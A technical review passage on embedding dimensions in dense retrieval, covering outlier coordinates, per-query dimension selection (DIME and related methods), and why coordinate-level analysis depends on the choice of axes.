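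Removing leading components does not always help. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources, removing the first component left MiniLM's Recall@10 unchanged at 0.70, while applying LEACE with the source labels raised it to 0.75. MiniLM also encodes the source, but mostly outside its leading components. Its first two contained 27% of the linear information about the source, compared with 87% for multilingual E5-small.

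Removing more directions can also lower performance on other tasks. Kiepura and colleagues applied the changes they had fitted on one collection to five other legal retrieval tasks. Removing about 20 components lowered the average nDCG@10 on those tasks by 0.006 to 0.017. Fan and colleagues ran a similar test with LEACE, which removes far fewer directions, and found no loss. Whether a direction is harmful also depends on what users want. Someone who reads only French may prefer an encoder that ranks French documents first.

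These studies removed directions, which may be spread over many coordinates, so they don't identify any single coordinate as harmful. Differences in language also can't explain the degrading dimensions on NanoBEIR, because all its texts are in English. Other properties that don't matter for relevance, such as length or formality, could have a similar effect there. Testing this would require labeling the texts for those properties and comparing retrieval scores before and after erasing each property from the embeddings.

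Erasing an irrelevant property doesn't always help. Fan and colleagues found no improvement from erasing the source of English news articles drawn from dozens of outlets, with only a few articles from each. They also note that an earlier study had mixed results from erasing language in multilingual retrieval, perhaps because it used short queries rather than whole documents.

### Outlier dimensions inside language models

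Some coordinates take values far outside the range of the others. Early studies found these outlier dimensions both essential and harmful. The findings seem contradictory because the studies measured different things.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for outliers in a model's weights. Each layer of BERT ends with a normalisation step that rescales the vector, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. In the base version, coordinates 308 and 381 had abnormal factors and constants in at least half of the layers. Kovaleva and colleagues set these factors and constants to zero in every layer, so both coordinates were zero in each layer's output.

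In models already fine-tuned for a task, blanking out the outlier coordinates lowered the score by 44 points on rating the similarity of sentences and by 28 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Blanking out two random coordinates changed the scores by about a point at most. But when the outliers were blanked out before fine-tuning, scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points, evidently because the models learned to use other coordinates during fine-tuning.

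The large losses show how much the later layers relied on the outliers, not what the outliers contribute to a finished embedding. Blanking out a coordinate at every layer disrupts the computation of all the others, whereas deleting it from the output leaves them unchanged.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied how outlier coordinates affect cosine similarity. They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In one layer of the language model XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine. In the final layer of GPT-2, three coordinates accounted for 97%.

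A coordinate with a large average contribution distorts comparisons when its values also vary between vectors. If it had the same large value in every vector, it would raise all the cosines towards one but leave their order nearly unchanged. To test for distortion, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate with the largest contribution and compared the new cosines with the old. In the next-to-last layer of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. For word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, they explained 99.8%.

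Yet zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' next-word probabilities. The values of these coordinates mostly reflected whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text, which has little to do with its meaning.

Rescaling the coordinates largely solved the problem. When Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates still had far more variance than the others.

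### Why an outlier can suit a classifier and distort cosine

An outlier can be as informative as any other coordinate and still lower performance because of its scale. In the earlier example, nine dimensions each contribute a term with a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 1. If the tenth contributes a term three times as large, with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 9, its mean is still 0.3 times its standard deviation, as it is for the others.

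| Treatment of the tenth dimension | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Keep it as it is | 80.2% |
| Delete it | 81.6% |
| Scale its term down to the size of the others | 82.9% |

Deleting the outlier coordinate helps because that coordinate contributes half of the noise but only a quarter of the signal. Rescaling it helps more because its information is kept. A trained classifier can rescale the outlier by giving it a third of the weight of the other coordinates, but a fixed cosine similarity has no trained weights to offset the outlier's large values.

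Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, measured how accurate a classifier can be when it uses only one outlier dimension. They fine-tuned eight language models on five binary classification tasks. For each model, they took the dimension with the highest variance and chose the threshold on it that best separated the classes in the training data. They then compared this classifier's accuracy with that of the full model.

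| Model | Full model, average accuracy | One outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

A threshold works equally well at any scale, so the coordinate's large variance does no harm here. The result varies widely between models, and Rudman and colleagues warn against generalising from any one of them. Even in BERT, other outliers could be highly informative. On a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance did almost as well as the full model.

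These models had been fine-tuned for the same tasks Rudman and colleagues tested them on, so fine-tuning may have put the information into the outliers. The finding doesn't directly apply to a general-purpose encoder with fixed weights, but it does show that outliers aren't always noise.

### Removing outliers from finished embeddings

The main evidence for finished embeddings is the test in which Takeshita and colleagues deleted either the outlier coordinates or the same number of other coordinates. The table gives nDCG@10 on NanoBEIR for all six encoders.

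| Encoder | Outliers | Without the outliers | Without as many others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (base) | 5 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Contriever | 3 | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| E5 (large) | 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| E5-Mistral | 32 | 0.651 | 0.626 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 2 | 0.483 | 0.483 |
| Sentence-T5 (base) | 2 | 0.489 | 0.489 |

Only E5-Mistral improved noticeably. Of its 19 most harmful dimensions, 12 are also among its 32 outliers, compared with an average of 0.15 expected if the two properties were unrelated. Outliers are therefore a good explanation for the largest harmful effects in this encoder, but they can't explain the hundreds of degrading dimensions in the other encoders, which have at most five outliers each.

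Takeshita and colleagues identified the outliers from the average query embedding, which suggests how outliers might do harm. Suppose coordinate i has roughly the same large value c in every query. It then adds about c × dᵢ to the dot product with each document, where dᵢ is the document's value in that coordinate, so documents with a high dᵢ move up the ranking for every query, whatever its subject. If dᵢ is also nearly constant across documents, the ranking barely changes. This could be why 20 of E5-Mistral's 32 outliers are not among its most harmful dimensions, but the study doesn't report how much their values vary.

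A larger study also puts E5-Mistral in a different group from most encoders trained for similarity. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, using seven datasets of sentence pairs and scoring by rank correlation with the correct labels. Parupudi called an encoder "crowded" if one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. The nine crowded encoders were E5-Mistral and eight language models without contrastive training.

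E5-Mistral's largest coordinate held 2.6% of the variance, about a hundred times an equal share among its 4,096 coordinates. E5-large's largest coordinate held 0.2%, about twice an equal share, and the model hardly changed when Takeshita and colleagues deleted its outlier. GPT-2's largest coordinate held 41%.

The best alternative measure beat cosine by an average of 0.055 on the crowded encoders, but by only 0.001 on the other ten. One of the most successful alternatives compares only the rank order of the coordinates within each vector, so a very large value counts only as the highest rank.

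Parupudi then removed the ten leading principal components from every encoder's embeddings and, as a control, ten random directions. On the crowded encoders, removing the leading components raised cosine's average score from 0.324 to 0.417, and all nine encoders improved. It also eliminated 87% of the alternative measures' advantage, while removing random directions eliminated 10%. On the other ten encoders, removing the leading components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those components carried useful information.

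This supports the view that a few directions with very high variance can distort cosine similarity. However, the evidence doesn't cover retrieval, and it concerns principal components, whereas Takeshita and colleagues deleted coordinates. Removing a component also removes any useful information in it, so the gain is the benefit of removing noise minus the harm of losing that information.

For E5-Mistral, one could test whether the 32 outliers lower performance because of their scale or the information they contain by rescaling them to the same variance as the other coordinates instead of deleting them. If that raised nDCG@10 above 0.651, the outliers would contain useful retrieval information that their scale had obscured. If it gave a lower score than deletion, they would be harmful even at an ordinary size.

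## Dimensions that help one query and hurt another

A leave-one-out effect is an average over all the queries in a benchmark, so it can hide larger, opposite effects on individual queries. Suppose that deleting a dimension raises nDCG@10 by 0.1 on 30 of NanoBEIR's 649 queries, lowers it by 0.1 on 25 others and doesn't change it on the rest. The dimension counts as degrading, although it helps almost as many queries as it hurts. Deleting it for every query raises the average by 0.0008, while deleting it only for the 30 queries it hurts would raise the average by 0.0046.

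Faggioli, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Dimension Importance Estimation for Dense Information Retrieval*, proposed choosing a separate set of dimensions for each query. The gains they reported are much larger than any from deleting a single dimension for all queries.

### One subspace per query

They start from the conjecture that, for each query, there is a lower-dimensional part of the embedding space in which the query and its relevant documents lie closer together than in the full space, and that this part differs from query to query. They call this the manifold clustering hypothesis. They argue that an encoder has a fixed number of dimensions and that training arranges the embeddings to work well over all queries. Training therefore rarely sets a coordinate to exactly zero just because one query doesn't need it, and the unneeded coordinates add noise to that query's dot products.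 A later journal article, *Getting off the DIME*, restates the hypothesis.

Such a subspace could be curved or run at an angle to the axes. Faggioli and colleagues consider only the subspaces formed by setting some coordinates to zero. An encoder with 768 dimensions still has 2⁷⁶⁸ of these, or about 10²³¹, which is far too many to search.

They avoid the search by assuming that the dimensions contribute independently. For a given query, each dimension i gets a score u(i). If u(i) is greater than u(j), they assume that replacing j with i in any set of dimensions improves the ranking. The best set of k dimensions is then the k with the highest scores, so they only have to choose k. They tested ten sizes, from 10% to 100% of the dimensions. A rule for computing u is called a dimension importance estimator, or DIME.

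The assumption is false in general. As with Shapley values, duplicate coordinates get the same score, so a DIME keeps both or drops both.

### The scores

Faggioli and colleagues tried five estimators, which need different amounts of information.

| Estimator | Score of dimension i | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | absolute value of qᵢ | the query |
| Pseudo-relevance feedback (PRF) | qᵢpᵢ, where p is the average of the top 1, 2 or 5 documents | a first search |
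| Language model (LLM) | qᵢaᵢ, where a is the embedding of GPT-4's answer to the query | a generated answer |
| Active feedback | qᵢsᵢ, where s is a relevant document | one relevance label |
| Oracle | correlation of qᵢdᵢ with the relevance labels, over all labelled documents d | all the labels |

Pseudo-relevance feedback (PRF) is an old search technique that treats the top results of a first search as relevant without checking them. Suppose a query q = (0.6, 0.5, −0.4, 0.1) has the top document p = (0.5, −0.3, −0.6, 0.7). The products qᵢpᵢ are 0.30, −0.15, 0.24 and 0.07. If we keep the two dimensions with the largest products, we keep the first and third, while the magnitude score would keep the first and second. PRF drops the second because it has opposite signs in the query and the document, even though it is large in the query.

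The search system then sets the dropped coordinates to zero in the query and leaves the stored documents unchanged, so nobody has to rebuild the index. With the dot product, this ranks the documents exactly as deleting the coordinates would. With the recomputed cosine that Takeshita and colleagues used, the ranking can differ from the one deletion gives, because zeroing only the query leaves the document vectors at their full lengths.

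### Results in 2024

The experiments used three retrievers with 768-dimensional embeddings: ANCE, Contriever and TAS-B. TAS-B learned to imitate slower, more accurate models. The test collections DL '19, DL '20 and DL-Hard contain 43, 54 and 50 queries, respectively, over MS MARCO, a large set of web passages on which all three retrievers had been trained. A fourth collection, Robust '04, has 249 queries over a different corpus.

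The oracle raised ANCE's nDCG@10 on Robust '04 from 0.360 to 0.677, and raised TAS-B's by 0.332 using 40% of its dimensions. For Contriever and TAS-B, even the best tenth of the dimensions nearly always beat the full embedding. Their scores declined when the oracle kept more than 60 to 70% of the dimensions, so Faggioli and colleagues infer that some 20 to 30% are harmful. On DL '19 and DL '20, however, ANCE needed at least 70 to 80% of its dimensions to match its full score, and it did best with about 90%.

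Estimators that use no relevance labels produced much smaller gains. The best result was for Contriever on DL '19, where the language-model score with 60% of the dimensions raised nDCG@10 from 0.675 to 0.752, a gain of 11.5%. PRF with a single document raised Contriever's nDCG@10 from 0.672 to 0.711 on DL '20 and from 0.499 to 0.527 on Robust '04. None of these estimators improved ANCE significantly. The magnitude score gave no significant gain for any encoder, so the size of a query coordinate is a poor guide to its usefulness.

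With active feedback, a single relevant document raised TAS-B's score on DL-Hard from 0.384 to 0.608. Part of this gain may be trivial, because keeping the coordinates on which the query agrees with a document moves that document up the ranking, and the description of the test includes no step that removes that document before scoring.

### Why the oracle's gains overstate the harm

The oracle selects each query's dimensions using the same labels later used to score the ranking, so Faggioli and colleagues present it as an upper bound. This is more circular than selecting one set of dimensions for a whole benchmark, because each query's selection is fitted to its own answers.

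Selecting dimensions this way improves the ranking even when the vectors are random. Suppose a query has 100 labelled documents, half of them relevant, and every term qᵢdᵢ is noise with a standard deviation of 1. About half of the 768 dimensions will correlate positively with the labels by chance, and in each of these the relevant documents average about 0.16 more than the irrelevant ones. If we keep only those 384 dimensions, the differences add up to 61, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 19. A relevant document then outranks an irrelevant one in about 99% of pairs, up from 50% without selection. With 400 labelled documents, the figure is still 87%.

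In a full collection, random vectors would score far lower than this, because the labelled documents would compete with a huge number of unlabelled ones that the selection was not fitted to. A working encoder already places many labelled documents near the top, where the selection can reorder them. The whole gain from 0.360 to 0.677 may therefore not be an artefact, but the calculation shows that half of the dimensions can appear "harmful" even when none carries any information. To measure the real part of the gain, one could select dimensions using half of each query's labelled documents and rank only the other half.

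Pasin, Faggioli and colleagues, in *When Reducing Representations Improves Performance*, dropped the independence assumption and searched subsets of dimensions directly, again using the test labels. Their genetic algorithm starts from 100 random subsets, then recombines the best ones and makes occasional random changes for at most 500 rounds, testing up to 50,000 subsets per query. On Robust '04, it raised Contriever's nDCG@10 from 0.465 to 0.960 using an average of 55 dimensions.

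The result doesn't support their conclusion that fewer than 8% of the dimensions contribute positively to the ranking. The algorithm's objective rewarded small subsets, and with so many candidate subsets, some small ones will place a query's relevant documents at the top by luck. The score is also far higher than any the oracle reached, so the oracle is not a strict upper bound.

Pasin and colleagues also looked for a single subset of dimensions that serves all the queries in a collection. With that subset, Contriever gained 0.119 on DL '19, which has 43 queries, and 0.063 on Robust '04, which has 249. If part of the gain comes from fitting the subset to those particular queries, we would expect it to be smaller when there are more queries.

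Their last experiment comes close to testing a fixed set of harmful coordinates on held-out data. They learned a subset of coordinates to keep on DL '19, this time by maximising the gap between the average dot products of relevant and irrelevant documents, and applied it to two other collections. The subset left out 94 to 100 coordinates, depending on the encoder.

| Encoder | DL '19 (used for selection) | DL '20 | Robust '04 |
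|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B | 0.717 to 0.734 | 0.684 to 0.682 | 0.447 to 0.439 |
| Contriever | 0.674 to 0.683 | 0.672 to 0.671 | 0.465 to 0.462 |
| Dragon | 0.740 to 0.748 | 0.718 to 0.735 | 0.461 to 0.454 |

In five of the six transfers, nDCG@10 fell slightly. Those coordinates were nearly dispensable, but removing them did not improve results generally. The gains on DL '19 were small under this objective, so the experiment does not show whether removing a set that gives a large gain on one collection would also give some gain on another.

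### Newer encoders and more collections

Campagnano and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiments and obtained nearly the same figures. Contriever with the language-model score rose from 0.674 to 0.751 on DL '19. Most of their Robust '04 scores, including those of all three full embeddings, were lower than the originals, but dropping dimensions still helped. They then tried four newer encoders. The table gives nDCG@10 for the full embedding and for the best setting of each estimator.

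| Encoder | DL '19: full | PRF | LLM | Robust '04: full | PRF | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-m3 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.466 |
| mxbai | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.763 | 0.483 | 0.497 | 0.493 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 0.719 | 0.748 | 0.760 | 0.450 | 0.481 | 0.482 |
| arctic-v2 | 0.725 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.466 | 0.503 | 0.478 |

Every entry for PRF is the best of twelve settings on the test queries, so it is somewhat too high. Even so, all four encoders improved on both collections, so the 2024 gains were probably not peculiar to older models. There were exceptions elsewhere, such as arctic-v2 on DL '20, which scored 0.733 with all its dimensions and at most 0.719 with the language-model score.

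Results are less favourable on BEIR. Campagnano and colleagues ran PRF on 13 of its datasets with TAS-B and arctic-v2. With the best of the twelve settings for each dataset, TAS-B improved on seven and got worse on six, while arctic-v2 improved on six, got worse on six and tied on one. ArguAna, an argument retrieval dataset, gained the most, with TAS-B rising from 0.321 to 0.366. HotpotQA lost the most, with TAS-B falling from 0.584 to 0.567 even with the best setting. HotpotQA's questions require facts from two documents, and selecting dimensions based on the first document found may drop those needed to find the second. Campagnano and colleagues describe the benefits as consistent across datasets, which fits the TREC collections better than BEIR.

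The quality of the generated answer matters too. On DL '19, TAS-B scored 0.759 with answers from GPT-4 and 0.758 with answers from Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters. With a small DeepSeek model, whose answers were shorter, it scored 0.718, the same as with the full embedding.

### Subtracting what all documents have in common

A product such as qᵢpᵢ can be large for a coordinate that does nothing for the ranking. If every document has roughly the same high value in coordinate i, the query agrees with the relevant and the irrelevant documents alike. D'Erasmo, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, corrected for this by subtracting a second product:

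u(i) = qᵢ(αsᵢ − βmᵢ)

Here s is the feedback document or average, m is the average of a few documents from the bottom of the first 1,000 results, and α and β are positive constants. When α = β, a coordinate with the same value in s and m scores zero, however large that value is.

On DL '19, Contriever scored 0.677 with all its dimensions, 0.692 with PRF and 0.710 with corrected PRF. ANCE had gained little from the original estimators. With a generated answer, its score rose from 0.645 to 0.663 without the correction and to 0.706 with it. On Robust '04, Contriever with a generated answer scored 0.526 with or without the correction.

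When D'Erasmo and colleagues drew the low-ranked documents for m at random from the last 150 of the 1,000 results, the scores hardly changed. The correction helped less when the documents came from the bottom of the first 50 results. This suggests that the subtraction mainly removes a component that documents share, rather than anything specific to the irrelevant ones. But the comparison with the uncorrected estimators is uneven. The correction requires setting α, β and two numbers of documents, and the paper doesn't describe separate queries for setting them. It also reports the best result across the shares of dimensions kept.

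### A cut-off without tuning

The estimators rank the dimensions but don't determine how many to keep. Campagnano and colleagues had interpreted DIME as a way to remove noise from embeddings, and *Statistical Foundations of DIME* (D'Erasmo and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a rule for choosing how many dimensions to keep.

They assume that the query's embedding is a true signal θ, which stands for what the user wants, plus independent noise with variance ε² in every coordinate:

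qᵢ = θᵢ + εzᵢ

where zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The aim is to estimate θ with the smallest expected squared error. Keeping coordinate i as it is means estimating θᵢ by qᵢ, and the expected squared error is the noise variance, ε². Replacing the coordinate with zero gives a squared error of θᵢ². One should therefore keep the coordinate exactly when

θᵢ² > ε²

The true signal θᵢ is unknown, but the DIME score u(i) = qᵢdᵢ can estimate its square. If a relevant document is the same signal plus its own independent noise, the noise averages out in the product and the expected value of qᵢdᵢ is θᵢ². The expected value of qᵢ² is θᵢ² + ε², because the query's noise is multiplied by itself. Averaging qᵢ² − u(i) over all coordinates therefore estimates ε².

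In the four-dimensional example, the squares of the query's coordinates add up to 0.78 and the PRF scores add up to 0.46, so the estimated noise variance is (0.78 − 0.46) / 4 = 0.08. The first and third coordinates stay because their scores, 0.30 and 0.24, are above this estimate. The fourth is dropped because its score, 0.07, is just below it.

| Encoder | Version | DL '19 | DL '20 | DL-Hard | Robust '04 |
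|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | full | 0.677 | 0.666 | 0.375 | 0.480 |
| | PRF | 0.695 | 0.687 | 0.393 | 0.481 |
| | LLM | 0.741 | 0.700 | 0.387 | 0.524 |
| TAS-B | full | 0.719 | 0.685 | 0.374 | 0.428 |
| | PRF | 0.738 | 0.707 | 0.382 | 0.444 |
| | LLM | 0.766 | 0.702 | 0.405 | 0.472 |
| ANCE | full | 0.645 | 0.646 | 0.334 | 0.384 |
| | PRF | 0.650 | 0.645 | 0.331 | 0.386 |
| | LLM | 0.656 | 0.651 | 0.336 | 0.387 |

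This rule produces mixed gains in nDCG@10. Contriever with PRF improved from 0.677 to 0.695 on DL '19 but only from 0.480 to 0.481 on Robust '04. The language-model score did better for Contriever and TAS-B on most collections. The rule kept on average 43 to 63% of the dimensions for these two encoders and 92 to 94% for ANCE, whose scores barely changed. These results are more trustworthy than those with a cut-off tuned on the test queries. However, the reported significance tests compare the rule with fixed cut-offs, not with the full embedding.

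Two of the assumptions are doubtful. The errors in the query and in the top-ranked documents aren't independent, because the first search ranks a document at the top partly because its errors happen to agree with the query's. PRF scores therefore overestimate the signal. The rule also minimises the error in estimating the query, which doesn't necessarily help separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. For example, a coordinate with a strong signal that all documents share passes the test but doesn't improve the ranking.

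### A selector trained on labelled queries

*Learning to Select* (2026) trains a model to predict which dimensions are useful for a query, instead of guessing them from feedback. For each training query, the method averages the embeddings of the relevant documents into p. It then samples 64 irrelevant documents from the 1,000 most similar to the query and averages their embeddings into n. Dimension i of the query embedding q gets the score qᵢ(pᵢ − nᵢ), and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. A single linear layer learns to predict these shares from the query embedding alone. At test time, the system keeps the query coordinates with the highest predicted shares and sets the rest to zero, without a first search or a generated answer.

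The experiments covered seven encoders, with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, and three datasets: SciFact, NFCorpus and MS MARCO. The selector was trained on one set of queries and tested on others from the same dataset, so its results aren't circular like the oracle's. For comparison, the researchers trained an adapter, which multiplies all query and document embeddings by one learned matrix. The table shows selected nDCG@10 results.

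| Dataset | Encoder | Full | Adapter | Selector, best share | Selector, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Qwen 0.6B | 0.702 | 0.774 | 0.845 | 0.839 |
| SciFact | Qwen 8B | 0.783 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.881 |
| SciFact | LLM2Vec-Mistral | 0.773 | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| MS MARCO | Qwen 0.6B | 0.562 | 0.607 | 0.609 | 0.601 |
| MS MARCO | GritLM | 0.536 | 0.593 | 0.632 | 0.631 |
| NFCorpus | Qwen 0.6B | 0.377 | 0.371 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
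| NFCorpus | LLM2Vec-Mistral | 0.407 | 0.417 | 0.412 | 0.405 |

The largest gain was for Qwen 0.6B on SciFact, from 0.702 to 0.845. Gains on NFCorpus were mostly between 0.01 and 0.03. These figures are somewhat inflated because the share of dimensions kept was the best-scoring of 50 cut-offs, all tried on the test queries. Keeping 30% of the dimensions in every case gave almost the same scores. At that setting, the selector beat the full embedding in 20 of the 21 combinations of encoder and dataset and beat the adapter in 15. The 30% setting was also chosen from test results, but using a single value for all 21 combinations leaves little room for fitting to the test queries.

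PRF, which uses no labels, did far worse in the same experiments. Even at its best cut-off, it raised the seven encoders' scores by 0.018 to 0.033 on MS MARCO and by no more than 0.005 on SciFact. The pattern was similar when the selector was trained on queries that a language model had written for the documents. Qwen 8B improved from 0.646 to 0.697 on MS MARCO but only from 0.783 to 0.785 on SciFact. Most of the SciFact gain therefore depends on having SciFact's own labels. The selector may be learning what matters in that collection of scientific abstracts, and no experiment tested it on a collection it hadn't trained on.

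The selections also bear on whether some dimensions harm queries in general. For Qwen 8B and GritLM, the researchers compared the 2,048 dimensions (out of 4,096) selected for one training query with those selected for another. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of dimensions in both sets divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.34 on SciFact and 0.36 to 0.37 on MS MARCO, compared with about 0.33 expected for two random halves.

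If the selector left out the same 20% of the dimensions for every query and otherwise chose at random, the index would be about 0.45. The observed values are consistent with it leaving out at most about 1% of the dimensions for every query on SciFact and 7% on MS MARCO. For these two encoders, then, most of the dimensions left out for a typical query are used for other queries. Similar queries shared more dimensions than dissimilar ones, so the selection isn't arbitrary.

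### Masking as a way of editing the query

All of these methods change the query vector and nothing else. Setting coordinates to zero multiplies each qᵢ by a weight wᵢ of 0 or 1, and the new score of a document is

w₁q₁d₁ + w₂q₂d₂ + … + wₙqₙdₙ

If q has no zero coordinates, multiplying each coordinate by an arbitrary weight can turn q into any other vector. Masks are a small subset of these edits, and a better ranking after masking shows only that the new query vector is better than the old one.

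PRF masking keeps the k coordinates with the highest products qᵢpᵢ, where q is the query and p is the feedback document. The dot product of the masked query with p is the sum of these products, so no other choice of k coordinates gives a larger one. In the four-dimensional example, masking the second and fourth coordinates raises the cosine between query and document from 0.48 to 0.69.

Search engines have long achieved this effect with the Rocchio method, from 1971, which adds a multiple of the feedback document to the query. In the example, adding half of p to q gives (0.85, 0.35, −0.7, 0.45) and a cosine of 0.78, while keeping all four coordinates. Faggioli and colleagues distinguish the two methods because Rocchio shifts the query while DIME projects it onto a subspace. But their experiments compare DIME only with the unmodified query, so they don't show that discarding coordinates works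 better than shifting the query towards the same document.

The noise model behind the automatic cut-off also favours gentler edits. If one multiplies qᵢ by a weight f, the expected squared error is (1 − f)²θᵢ² + f²ε², which is smallest at

f = θᵢ² / (θᵢ² + ε²)

This weight is zero only if the coordinate has no signal. When signal and noise are equally strong, keeping or dropping the coordinate gives an error of ε², while halving it gives ε²/2. D'Erasmo and colleagues note that keeping or dropping a coordinate is a special case of such weighting. Under their assumptions, most of the dropped coordinates therefore contain usable information, and dropping them helps because they had too much weight, as in the equal-weights condition for retrieval.

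A generated answer complicates the interpretation further because it adds knowledge that the query's embedding may lack. The query "what is an active margin" could concern geology or finance. An answer about tectonic plates resolves the ambiguity, and a mask based on that answer favours geological passages even if none of the encoder's coordinates is faulty.

The adapter results support the same conclusion on one dataset. On MS MARCO, training the selector on top of the adapter raised Qwen 8B's score to 0.731, from 0.698 with the adapter alone. On SciFact, the selector did not improve on the adapter's 0.883 for either of the two encoders tested. No mask improved the ranking there once the adapter had reweighted and mixed all the dimensions in the same way for every query.

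## Whether a single coordinate is the right unit

Leave-one-out effects, masks and importance scores all treat a coordinate as a natural part of an embedding. But applying the same rotation to all of an encoder's embeddings leaves every ranking unchanged, and it can change which coordinates lower task performance. Scoring coordinates therefore makes most sense if training gives the axes a special role. If it doesn't, another way of dividing up the embedding may work better.

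### The same rankings, different degrading coordinates

Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which means that RᵀR is the identity matrix. The dot product of two rotated embeddings is

(Rq) · (Rd) = qᵀRᵀRd = q · d

Setting d equal to q shows that lengths don't change either, so cosines also stay the same. An encoder that outputs Rx instead of x therefore has the same nDCG@10 on every benchmark.

Deletion does not have this property. Let rᵢ be row i of R. Coordinate i of the rotated query is rᵢ · q, so deleting that coordinate leaves a dot product of

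q · d − (rᵢ · q)(rᵢ · d)

Removing the direction rᵢ from the original embeddings gives the same result. Any unit vector can be a row of some rotation, so the n coordinate axes are only one of infinitely many sets of n perpendicular directions.

In a two-dimensional example, the query is (1, 1), and there is one relevant and one irrelevant document. The relevant document's embedding minus the irrelevant one's is (1 + e₁, e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal noise. The relevant document ranks higher if 1 + e₁ + e₂ is positive. This sum has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the order is right with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76.0%. The second coordinate adds only noise, so deleting it raises the probability to Φ(1), or 84.1%.

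Rotating all the vectors clockwise by 45 degrees turns the query into (√2, 0) and the first coordinate of the difference into (1 + e₁ + e₂)/√2. Their dot product is still 1 + e₁ + e₂, so the documents keep their order in every case. Neither deletion now improves the ranking. Deleting coordinate 2 has no effect because the query is zero there, and deleting coordinate 1 gives every document a score of zero, so their order is random.

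| Clockwise rotation | Both coordinates | Without coordinate 1 | Without coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 76.0% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 30° | 76.0% | 30.9% | 80.7% |
| 45° | 76.0% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| 60° | 76.0% | 80.7% | 69.1% |

Coordinate 2 is degrading at rotations of 0 and 30 degrees, coordinate 1 is degrading at 60, and neither is at 45. The noise that hurts the ranking is present at every angle, but at 45 degrees deleting one coordinate can't separate it from the signal. Shapley values also depend on the axes, and are 0.301 and −0.041 at 0 degrees but 0.260 and 0 at 45 degrees.

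The argument also applies to logistic regression with the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights. Rotating the weights along with the embeddings leaves the predictions and the penalty unchanged, so accuracy stays the same, but the effects of deleting individual coordinates change.

A rotated copy of MPNet would perform identically on NanoBEIR but could have more or fewer than 595 degrading dimensions. The difference between MPNet's share of degrading dimensions (77%) and Sentence-T5's (27%) is therefore partly due to the axes each model happens to use.

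### How training can favour the axes

The axes of a trained model need not be arbitrary, because some operations in a neural network treat coordinates differently from other directions. For example, ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and replaces negative values with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. Rotating (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which has length √2 and which ReLU leaves unchanged. The axes of an encoder that applied ReLU to its final vector would therefore not be arbitrary.

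Transformers mostly apply such functions inside their layers, not to the residual stream, the vector that passes from one layer to the next. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter language model at the AI company Anthropic. This is surprising because, as they explain, each layer reads and writes the residual stream through matrices that could absorb any rotation, so one would expect it to have no "privileged basis", or set of axes with special properties.

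Their test for a privileged basis uses kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. If a model represents its features along random directions, the coordinates of a vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's vectors had a much higher kurtosis, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3. High kurtosis is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary.

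Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the extreme values. One was layer normalisation, which multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. They replaced it with a version that works the same way in any rotated coordinate system, but the extreme values remained. Another was rounding error, which could favour putting large and small features in separate coordinates, but rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss.

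They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of its residual stream was close to 3. The extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their calculations. Training therefore produced a privileged basis even though the model didn't need one to work well.

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 0.1). Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, so rotating the weights rotates the step with them. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its first step is about the same size for both weights, along (1, 1) if we ignore the sign. After a clockwise rotation of 45 degrees, the gradient is (2.19, −2.05), and Adam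 steps along (1, −1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from the original (1, 1) even though the problem is the same.

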